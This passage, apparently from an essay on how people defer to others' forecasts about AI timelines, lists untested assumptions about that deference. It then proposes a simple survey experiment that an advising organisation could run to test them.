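For the other steps, nobody appears to have checked whether people can predict how far they would follow a source whose timeline moved by ten years, whether people who can name a counterargument rely less on others, or whether Benson-Tilsen's signs identify people who are deferring. An organisation that advises hundreds of people a year could test some of this cheaply. It could ask all of them these questions, tell half of them when a forecaster they had named changed a date, and check a few months later whose timelines and plans had changed as they had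 predicted.
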